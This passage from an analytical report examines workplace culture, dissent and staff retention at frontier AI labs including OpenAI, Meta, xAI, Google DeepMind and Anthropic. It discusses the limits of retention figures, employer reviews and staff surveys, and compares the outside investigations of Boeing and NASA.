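Many insiders who have criticised OpenAI and Anthropic left in protest or lost their jobs, but Calvin French-Owen left OpenAI in June 2025 because he was "craving a fresh start". His account and testimony from Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind help show which complaints about mission-led labs also come up elsewhere.

### A contented leaver from OpenAI

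French-Owen worked at OpenAI as an engineer for about 13 months (Shibu, 2025, *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*). He had previously founded a company and found it hard to become one employee among thousands. He published *Reflections on OpenAI* on his site, calv.info, three weeks after he left, so new colleagues had little time to influence it. But he had reasons to be kind. He thanked about thirty people by name or initials and thought he might go back. He doesn't mention his shares, but on a normal four-year vesting schedule he would have earned about a quarter of them.

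During French-Owen's time at OpenAI, the company grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000. Nearly all its leaders were doing very different jobs than they had two or three years earlier, and he attributes about 70 percent of leaders' departures to that change alone. His figure is a guess, but executives do often leave because their job has changed.

He confirms Hao's description of a secretive company. He couldn't tell outsiders in any detail what he was working on, and OpenAI restricted access to some Slack workspaces and to its financial figures. He attributes the secrecy to outside scrutiny, since he regularly learned news about OpenAI from press reports before the company told its own staff.

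He also worked very long hours, mainly to launch Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He came back early from paternity leave. A team of about 17 built the product in seven weeks, and most nights he worked until 11 or midnight, then got up with a newborn at 5:30 and was back in the office at seven. He remembers this as a highlight of his career. Other teams kept a steadier pace, so the hours seem to have depended more on launches than on any general test of devotion.

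French-Owen's account is good evidence that OpenAI's staff don't wait for their leader's instructions. When he asked about the plan for the next quarter, he learned that there wasn't one. Small groups built three or four versions of Codex without asking permission, and the company later decided to launch one. Altman and Brockman often commented on Slack, but the team that would do the work usually made the decision. The freedom he describes was in engineering, and he doesn't say what happened to people who questioned whether OpenAI should be building AGI.

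French-Owen thought everyone he met at OpenAI was trying to do the right thing. Robinson, who later called the culture broken, said much the same about his colleagues. Both also described a fast pace, but French-Owen admired the speed of the Codex launch, while Robinson, who wrote safety reports, worried about what people could miss in a rushed launch.

French-Owen and Leike could both be right about safety at OpenAI, because they described different kinds of work. Leike said the company had left his team, which worked on systems far more capable than people, badly short of resources. French-Owen saw many people working on safety, but mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, and less on AI that seeks power. He joined in the month Leike resigned, so he could not have compared the company before and after. His account also fits Coxon's later complaint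 that many OpenAI employees had not taken in the stakes.

The colleagues who had been at OpenAI longest were the most likely to see it as a research lab or a non-profit trying to do good. Rapid hiring may have brought in people who shared the founders' beliefs less, or people who held those beliefs may have stayed longer.

### Fear without a shared mission at Meta

Tijmen Blankevoort, a research scientist who worked on Meta's Llama models, resigned in 2025 and wrote a 2,000-word essay about the company's generative AI group. *Meta researcher criticizes company’s AI culture in scathing essay* (2025) reports that he had yet to meet anyone there who truly enjoyed it. NDTV's *Metastatic Cancer* (2025), titled after his description of the culture, quotes him as writing, "We are in a culture of fear." Sahiba Sharma's *Meta AI Division Faces Internal Crisis Amid Culture of Fear* (2025) reports that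 he blamed performance reviews and repeated layoffs, and complained that the group lacked a clear mission.

Blankevoort posted the essay on Meta's internal bulletin board, and The Information then reported on it. He was writing for colleagues who could contradict him, so his account carries more weight than an interview with a stranger would. He had already resigned and no longer had to fear a bad performance review, but he could speak only for the people he knew.

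His essay describes fear in a group that, by his account, had no strong shared belief. People were afraid of a low rating or a layoff, which could happen whatever they thought about AGI. An Anthropic employee who says that colleagues are afraid might be describing the same thing. To connect the fear with the mission, the employee would have to specify what people are afraid to say and what happened to someone who said it.

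Joshua Saxe, who also worked on Llama and on the security of language models, left Meta by choice in February 2026. In *What it was like working on LLMs and security at Meta (2022-2026)*, he writes "I loved my time at Meta" and calls its engineering culture the most exciting he has known. His account contradicts Blankevoort's claim that nobody enjoyed working there, though he adds that at its worst Meta felt like "a perverse psychology experiment". He was also embarrassed by incentives to keep people scrolling through Instagram videos.

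Saxe counted the days between his share vesting dates and daydreamed about quitting on the morning after almost every one. Meta was a public company, so he could sell his shares without its help, whereas OpenAI's staff needed their company to arrange a sale. The next instalment still gave him a reason to stay, as it may for doubters at Anthropic.

### Obedience to Musk at xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023, saying it would be a safer alternative to OpenAI. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. Former xAI staff say Musk had enormous authority at the company, but they say little about a shared moral purpose.

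The most extreme claim about hours comes from Mike Liberatore, a former finance chief who lasted 102 days and then joined OpenAI. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had spent seven days a week in the office and worked more than 120 hours a week, according to aiscroll's *5 of 12 Co-Founders Gone*. That comes to over 17 hours a day, so he may have been rounding up or counting every hour he was on call. His move to a competitor may also have given him a reason to exaggerate, but former colleagues could easily have disputed his post.

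*What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), an article in The Verge, quotes two anonymous former employees. One, who left early in 2026 and feared retaliation, said the company made many decisions about what to release in a group chat that included Musk and the whole staff. He also said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." The other, who left before a restructuring that February, said, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." Both thought xAI was only catching up with its competitors.

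Their complaint about safety has some support, because a new organisation chart that Musk published showed no safety team. Their account of Musk's authority is harder to check, and two people can't speak for the company. If they are right, xAI has one of the six features, the authority of a leader, in a strong form. But that authority doesn't look much like charisma in Lalich's sense, because people who keep quiet to protect their jobs may not admire him.

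Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI, joined in 2024 and rose quickly to a leadership post. In June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX, alleging that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, had dismissed him in September 2025, just before Kim was to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Kim said Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba ignored those instructions. Field's second source, by contrast, said Musk was deliberately making the model "more unhinged" because he equated safety with censorship.

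Both accounts could be accurate if Musk said different things at different times, or asked for testing while disliking restrictions on the model. Kim's version also helps his case, because it is harder to justify firing someone who was doing what the owner wanted. He is seeking damages and had just become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, so he has a financial and a professional interest in the story. But a lawsuit can force a company to produce its messages, and a calendar could show whether he was about to give the presentation. Neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately responded to the suit.

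By the end of March 2026, all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left, according to The Next Web (2026). Their reasons varied. Greg Yang had Lyme disease, Igor Babuschkin started an investment firm and Kyle Kosic moved to OpenAI. Ba left amid reported tension over demands for better models. Musk said that xAI had parted with some people in a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", The Decoder reported. In March he said the company "was not built right first time around", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). That November, the group that had been xAI laid off about 60 people who worked on its image and video tool, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. The turnover shows that the company was unstable, but it doesn't show why each person left.

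The co-founders' public statements don't settle it either. Curry (2026), in *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*, noted that Ba and Tony Wu, who left within a day of each other, both spoke warmly of xAI. Ba thanked Musk and promised to "stay close as a friend of the team" (Fortune, 2026). They may have meant it, but they also presumably owned shares in a company about to list on the stock market, and might one day want Musk as an investor or a customer.

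The shares may also have made it easier to leave. xAI's shareholders reportedly received $250 billion in new SpaceX shares in the merger, and Field suggests this gave departing staff money to pursue their own ideas. When SpaceX listed in June, more than 4,400 current and former employees, including welders and canteen workers, became millionaires on paper, according to 字母榜's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026), a Chinese article.

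### Non-competes and protest at Google DeepMind

Unlike labs in California, Google DeepMind, based in London, can use non-compete clauses to bar departing employees from joining a competitor for a time. British courts enforce these clauses if they find them reasonable, while California bans them in nearly all employment contracts. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* describes restrictions lasting months for staff on projects such as the Gemini model, and up to a year of paid leave for some senior researchers, a period one former employee called "forever in AI".

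Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, complained publicly in 2025 that staff kept asking him how to escape these terms. He had moved to Microsoft, which would benefit if DeepMind's researchers could leave sooner. Google told Business Insider that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests. The terms fit "high cost of leaving", but a commercial motive is enough to explain them, and they don't stop anyone from joining a university or changing their mind about AGI.

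DeepMind has also become more guarded about its research. It introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, according to a Financial Times report that Fortune (2026) cites. This made it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in its products.

The staff protest is about military work. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she told Biddle (2026) that she had thought of it as a "dream company". She began to doubt it when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's contract to supply computing and AI to Israel. In April 2026, the day after Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon, she stopped working and used up her sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October and told colleagues in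 her farewell letter that she no longer believed their technology would benefit society on balance.

Others shared her objection. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) says the BBC spoke to several DeepMind workers who had resigned or were leaving. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that Google was one of eight companies the US government named on 1 May in agreements on using AI in classified networks, and that Google says it oversees its public-sector work. The contracts are a matter of record, so outsiders can understand Liguori's complaint without relying on her impression of the office.

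She also published her employment agreement, which bars researchers from ever disparaging DeepMind. Many staff had signed such a clause as a condition of getting the job. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports that dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One said that even if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". The clause mainly restricted what staff could tell outsiders, and the discussion suggests that they could criticise the company fairly freely to one another.

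Liguori found no other frontier lab with such a restrictive clause. OpenAI's old exit agreements also banned criticism for life, but OpenAI dropped that term in 2024. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that DeepMind now plans to amend its contracts, and credits Liguori's campaign. Steinhorn's newsletter is sympathetic to the union drive, and Liguori took part in it before she resigned, so Steinhorn and Liguori both have an interest in presenting the change as a victory.

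On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. About 1,000 employees in product roles would qualify for membership, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), while Steinhorn says the union would represent 1,200. Organisers want staff to have the right to refuse work on ethical grounds. They told Steinhorn that the company says they may bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. A union official said management had treated earlier talks as "box-ticking", while DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents. The application is evidence of organised dissent, but it would take a ballot to measure how many people support it.

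### What a moral mission adds

The accounts suggest that many of the features people find sinister at Anthropic or OpenAI need no moral mission to explain them.

| What insiders describe | Where it appears in the accounts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Very long hours | OpenAI, xAI | Deadlines and competition |
| Secrecy towards outsiders | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind | Valuable research and fear of leaks |
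| Shares that make people hesitate to leave | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | Ordinary pay schedules and rising prices |
| Fear of speaking | OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepMind | Reviews, layoffs, contracts or a powerful owner |
| Job interviews that test moral seriousness about AI | Mainly Anthropic | The mission |
| Invitations to pledge shares to charity | Anthropic | The mission, through effective altruism |
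| A moral duty to stay ahead of worse rivals | Anthropic, and OpenAI in its early years | The mission, with commercial interests pointing the same way |

A cause that is common at other companies isn't necessarily the cause in a particular case. Fear at Anthropic, for example, might still come from its beliefs. A moral mission could also make an ordinary demand harder to refuse. An engineer asked to work on a coding tool at midnight might normally resent it and blame a manager, but may feel guilty about going home if they think the work may prevent a catastrophe.

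The mission also gives employees grounds for objecting. Robinson, Zarkesh and the three researchers OpenAI dismissed judged their employers by the companies' stated concern for safety, and Liguori's letter contrasts DeepMind's promise to "benefit humanity" with its military work. Blankevoort instead complained that his group had no clear purpose. But moral protest doesn't require a belief in AGI. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew the contract.

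One current DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff were more "Dario-pilled" than those at other labs, which Steinhorn explains as blindly following their founder and mission. This is a competitor's impression, and the same person said that some people at Anthropic were warming to the idea of organising. The five companies also differ in size, age, ownership and country, so comparing them as a whole can't isolate the effect of mission. The most useful comparison would be between people doing the same job at each lab, such as engineers who maintain computing clusters. A researcher could ask them what happened the last time they told a senior colleague that the company was wrong.

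## What retention figures, reviews and staff surveys can show

The accounts so far come from individuals or small groups, while Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees. Figures for whole workforces avoid that problem, but most record where people work, which is only loosely related to what they think.

### Who stays and who moves

The most quoted retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles. It counted how many of the people who had joined each company at least two years earlier stayed for at least two years.

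| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta (the whole company) | 64% |

Fortune (2025) described the 80 percent as the share of employees "hired over the last two years" who had stayed. That standard would be easier to meet because it would include people hired just a month earlier. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says the group joined between 2021 and early 2023, which fits SignalFire's own definition.

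Anthropic had few employees in those years. Vendrov remembered about forty in late 2022. If SignalFire's group numbered 60, 48 stayed, and one more departure would have lowered Anthropic's retention rate to DeepMind's. The gap with OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance, because closing it would have taken eight more departures.

The 80 percent is also less remarkable than it sounds. SignalFire (2026) found that about 9 percent of engineers leave each year at twelve large technology companies. At that rate, about 83 percent of a group would remain after two years. The comparison is rough, because new recruits usually leave faster than veterans and the Anthropic figure covers all kinds of staff, not only engineers. The 2026 edition gave no new retention rates for the labs.

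SignalFire relied on people's own LinkedIn profiles. Someone who resigns without a new job may not update their profile for months, which makes retention look higher than it is. SignalFire left out xAI because the company was too new, and it could not separate Meta's AI staff from other Meta employees.

SignalFire also has an interest in the subject, because it manages about $3 billion, invests in AI companies and advertises its database as an advantage over other investors. Two months after the report, it published *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), written with Nick Lewis, who ran recruiting for Anthropic's sales side. The article asserts without evidence that most employees stay because they believe in what they are building.

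Lewis is a better source on hiring. He said Anthropic was "comfortable turning away even top-tier talent" that did not connect deeply with its mission and values, so a named manager at the company confirms that it selects by belief. He also said interviewers need only 30 days at Anthropic, plus training, before they can assess candidates.

SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and almost eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. If these are ratios of head counts, differences in the labs' sizes could explain part of them. For example, if one lab has 2,000 engineers, another has 500, and 1 percent of each move to the other, twenty people leave the larger lab for the smaller and five go the other way. That is a ratio of four to one, even though engineers at both labs are equally likely to move. SignalFire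 expected some imbalance because Anthropic was the "hot new startup".

The best figures from 2026 come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies using public information. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers in 2025 for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left DeepMind in the latest twelve months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

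These ratios depend heavily on how fast a company grows. If two labs each lose 10 percent of their staff in a year, one that grows by 150 percent must hire 16 people for each person who leaves, while one that grows by 20 percent must hire only three.

A little algebra removes most of the effect. Growth is hires minus departures, so

departures as a share of starting staff = growth rate ÷ (hires per departure − 1)

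Zeki puts annual growth in research and engineering staff at about 152 percent for Anthropic and 97 percent for OpenAI. Dividing these rates by the 2025 ratios (21 for Anthropic and 4.7 for OpenAI) implies departures of about 7 percent at Anthropic and 21 percent at OpenAI. These are estimates, because the growth rates are averages since 2022. They suggest that Anthropic's researchers and engineers left less often than OpenAI's, and that growth accounts for only part of the difference between the ratios.

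### Four reasons to stay

SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) called retention a "culture report card", but left AI labs out of its analysis of long-term tenure because they had not existed for long enough. The label is doubtful because a healthy company-wide average can easily hide a frightened team. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) named Meta the best performer in SignalFire's report, with two engineers joining for each one who left. That summer, Blankevoort described a culture of fear in Meta's AI group. His group was a small part of the company, so both the figures and his account could be right.

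Low turnover at Anthropic has at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Why people might stay | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Devotion to the mission | People with few shares left to vest turn down better offers elsewhere |
| Good management | Departure rates differ sharply between teams on the same share terms |
| Unvested shares | Departures jump just after a vesting date |
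| Rapid growth | Anthropic's advantage shrinks once researchers compare people with equal time at each lab |

Anthropic has grown so fast that few of its staff have been there long enough to tire of it. *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median length of service was about nine months. SignalFire's two-year retention figure covers only people who joined by early 2023, which excludes this newer majority.

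Equity is an obvious alternative to devotion as an explanation for why employees stay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) puts employees' options and stock units at about $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million per employee, at the listing price of $83. This figure is gross, because employees have to pay to turn options into shares. Awards of this kind also normally include many that have not vested, so the total includes a large reward for staying.

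An earlier share sale is a poor test of loyalty, because an employee who cared only about money and expected the price to rise would also have kept their shares. In 2026, Anthropic let current and former staff sell shares at a valuation of $350 billion, and investors lined up as much as $6 billion to buy them. Staff sold less than the investors had hoped, which SightsIn Plus attributed to optimism about the company. The listing that November valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so keeping the shares was the more profitable choice.

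Comparing resignations before and after vesting dates would be a better test. Coxon said nobody's shares vest until they have worked at Anthropic for six months. If many more people resign in their seventh month than in their fifth, some of them were probably waiting for the money. This comparison would detect employees like Saxe, who daydreamed about quitting Meta on the morning after his shares vested.

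Anthropic's listing also lets employees sell stock. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 earnings, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked what it would mean for departures, in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To an Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* If 20 of every 1,000 employees left in the quarter before the second sale date and 60 left in the quarter after, those figures alone would not show whether the extra 40 had been waiting to sell or had left over a scandal that broke at the same time.

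A researcher could separate the two by looking at departures from OpenAI over the same months. OpenAI had not listed its shares and expected to do so in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A scare about AI in general would increase departures at both companies, while the chance to sell shares would affect only Anthropic. Even then, Anthropic's departure rate would not prove devotion or disbelief, because staff would still have unvested shares to stay for, and people who suddenly have $40 million often stop working.

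Outsiders can't make most of these comparisons, because only the companies know who left when and what they gave up. American securities rules require listed companies to describe their workforce where this matters to investors, but don't require them to report a turnover figure. Anthropic told investors that losing its culture as it grows could harm the business, according to Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026). Departure rates by team and length of service would help investors judge that risk.

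### Reviews on employer sites

Anonymous employer reviews on sites such as Glassdoor reflect employees' opinions more directly than job moves do, but the reviewers are self-selected. *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews* (2018), by Ioana Marinescu, Nadav Klein, Andrew Chamberlain and Morgan Smart, measured the resulting bias. Chamberlain was then Glassdoor's chief economist, so the team had unusually good data, but he also had an interest in the result.

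Glassdoor asks visitors to contribute a review if they want to keep reading. Researchers found that people who volunteered reviews gave the lowest and highest ratings more often than people who wrote them in return for access. This bias changed which industries ranked as the most satisfying to work in.

The two groups might have differed in other ways, so the team also ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks. They randomly assigned participants either to review their employers or to choose whether to write a review. The voluntary reviews were distributed differently from the required ones. A fairly large payment, or a message about helping others, brought the voluntary reviews closer to the required ones.

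Invented figures show how far this can distort the picture of a lab with 1,000 employees.

| Opinion of the lab | Staff | Share who write a review | Reviews | Share of all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate it (1 star) | 100 | 30% | 30 | 24% |
| Find it acceptable (3 stars) | 700 | 5% | 35 | 28% |
| Love it (5 stars) | 200 | 30% | 60 | 48% |

Most of the staff have moderate opinions, but 72 percent of the reviews are extreme. A reader of the reviews would think the lab was split between believers and bitter critics, which is how people often imagine a cult. The average rating would hardly reveal this distortion, since the reviews average 3.5 stars and the staff average 3.2.

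Employers can also influence the reviews. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal found more than 400 companies with unusual one-month surges in Glassdoor reviews, most of them disproportionately favourable. A recruiter may see nothing wrong with asking contented colleagues to post favourable reviews before a hiring drive. Contracts that forbid disparagement also make the reviews more favourable, because they discourage former staff from posting.

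Reviews are most useful to a jobseeker for specific facts that an outsider can check, and the star rating is much less useful. For example, if reviewers from different years and offices independently describe the same question in Anthropic's culture interview, the company probably asks it.

### Asking the staff

No frontier lab appears to have published a survey of how many employees feel able to raise concerns about AI risk. Labs could run one, since Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in 2025 about how Claude had changed their work and published the results. Lewis says the company has feedback forums, some of them anonymous, so it may already have relevant answers.

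An outside group could recruit insiders through social media or friends, but this would have the same problem as reviews. People with a grievance, or with friends in AI safety, would be the most likely to see the invitation and reply. From two hundred such answers, the group could learn that some staff are afraid and what they fear, but not what share of the workforce feels the same. A petition has the opposite bias, because it counts only people willing to sign their names.

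The response rate matters even when a company invites everyone. Suppose 60 percent of a lab's staff answer and 10 percent of those say they are afraid to raise concerns. The true share of frightened staff could then be anywhere from 6 percent, if nobody who ignored the survey was afraid, to 46 percent, if all of them were. With the same answers and a response rate of 90 percent, the range would be 9 to 19 percent. Frightened people have a particular reason to ignore a survey from their employer, so the upper part of the range is a realistic possibility.

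Survey researchers have a method for questions that people are afraid to answer. Each employee is asked whether they are afraid, and privately tosses a coin before answering. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully. A manager who sees a "yes" can't tell whether it came from fear or from the coin. If 60 percent of answers are "yes", the coin accounts for about 50 points. The other 10 come from the half of staff who answered truthfully, so about 20 percent of staff are afraid. The estimate is less precise than one from a direct question, and the method works only if staff trust it enough to follow the instructions.

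Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) creates a class of shares that gives employees other than the founders votes on certain limited matters. If staff ever vote on something contentious and the company publishes the count, outsiders will have a measure of staff opinion that covers more than the boldest employees.

### Whether the staff agree

An average survey score can hide disagreement among staff. If a lab scores 3 out of 5 on "I can tell senior people here that they are wrong about safety", everyone may have answered close to 3, or half the staff may feel safe doing this and the other half may not. A climate is shared by definition, so researchers check that people's answers agree before they say that a team or company has one.

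The usual measure comes from a 1984 paper by Lawrence James, Robert Demaree and Gerrit Wolf. It compares the spread of the actual answers with the spread that random answering would produce:

r_wg = 1 − s² ÷ σ²

Here s² is the variance of the answers, a measure of how far they lie from their average, and σ² is the variance expected if people answered at random. On a five-point scale with every answer equally likely, σ² is 2. A score of 1 means everybody gave the same answer, and 0 means they agreed no more than they would by chance.

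Two invented teams of 21 people answer the question about telling senior people they are wrong.

| Answer | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongly disagree) | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 (strongly agree) | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |
| Variance (s²) | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| r_wg | 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 | 1 − 1.8 ÷ 2 = 0.10 |

Researchers commonly require at least 0.70 before they treat a group's average as its climate. Team A meets that threshold, but Team B doesn't, so Team B has no shared climate on this question. A researcher should find out why four of its members gave low ratings and four gave high ones. The two groups may have different managers, or the unhappy four may be the ones who have tried to contradict someone.

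The cut-off is a convention, and the score depends on how random answers are assumed to be distributed. People tend to give their employers favourable answers even when they aren't thinking hard. If researchers assume that careless answers lean slightly to one side, they commonly set σ² to 1.34, which lowers Team A's score to 0.63. Cautious researchers report both scores.

High agreement also doesn't show that a climate is good, because r_wg measures only how similar people's answers are, while the average shows how favorable they are. A team in which everyone is terrified would score close to 1, and so would one in which everyone gives the answer the boss wants.

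For a company of thousands, it is more useful to compare survey answers between teams. If people in the same team answer much more alike than people in different teams, a former employee's claim that "everyone was afraid" may be true of their team but not of the company as a whole.

### How outsiders examined Boeing and NASA

Investigators usually need more than a questionnaire to find out whether employees dare to speak up. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress ordered a review of the company's safety culture in a 2020 law. The expert panel, which reported in February 2024, read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, drew on seven surveys, held over 250 interviews and met employees at six sites.

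The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. It also examined the position of Boeing employees who checked aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them from interference. The panel thought this was an improvement but still left room for retaliation, particularly over pay and who would be laid off first. It could conclude this from the reporting lines without proving that any manager had retaliated. A similar study of an AI lab would examine who sets the pay of the people who can delay a launch.

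The inquiry into the space shuttle Columbia had even stronger evidence. The shuttle broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, because a piece of foam had damaged its wing at launch. The investigation board reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held over 200 formal interviews, promising witnesses confidentiality. It found that engineers had tried three times during the flight to get pictures of the damage, and that managers had not followed up.

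One of those engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the decision wrong and close to irresponsible. In it he mentioned the NASA posters that said, "If it's not safe, say so." He showed the email to a colleague but never sent it to the managers. The board concluded that NASA's culture had "as much to do with this accident as the foam".

The board, like the scholars who studied Enron, was judging a culture after a disaster. But Rocha wrote his unsent email while the shuttle was still in orbit, so hindsight can't have influenced it. The email shows that a capable engineer had a specific doubt and kept it from the people who could act on it. A staff survey that month might have recorded only that he knew the official policy on speaking up.

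Nobody yet has comparable powers over an AI lab. METR audited OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's request. The outside evaluators Anthropic has embedded and those Altman promised access to also depend on the companies' consent. Courts can force a lab to hand over messages, as they did in Musk's lawsuit, but only messages relevant to the dispute. Congressional committees can demand documents and witnesses, though none appears to have used that power to examine a lab's culture.

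No independent body has a standing right to read a lab's internal messages, choose which employees to interview in confidence and publish its findings on whether they dare to speak up. An evaluator that works at a lab's invitation has to consider whether the lab will invite it back. Boeing had to satisfy the FAA, which could withdraw the company's authority to certify aircraft, but no AI lab needs a comparable permit to train a model.
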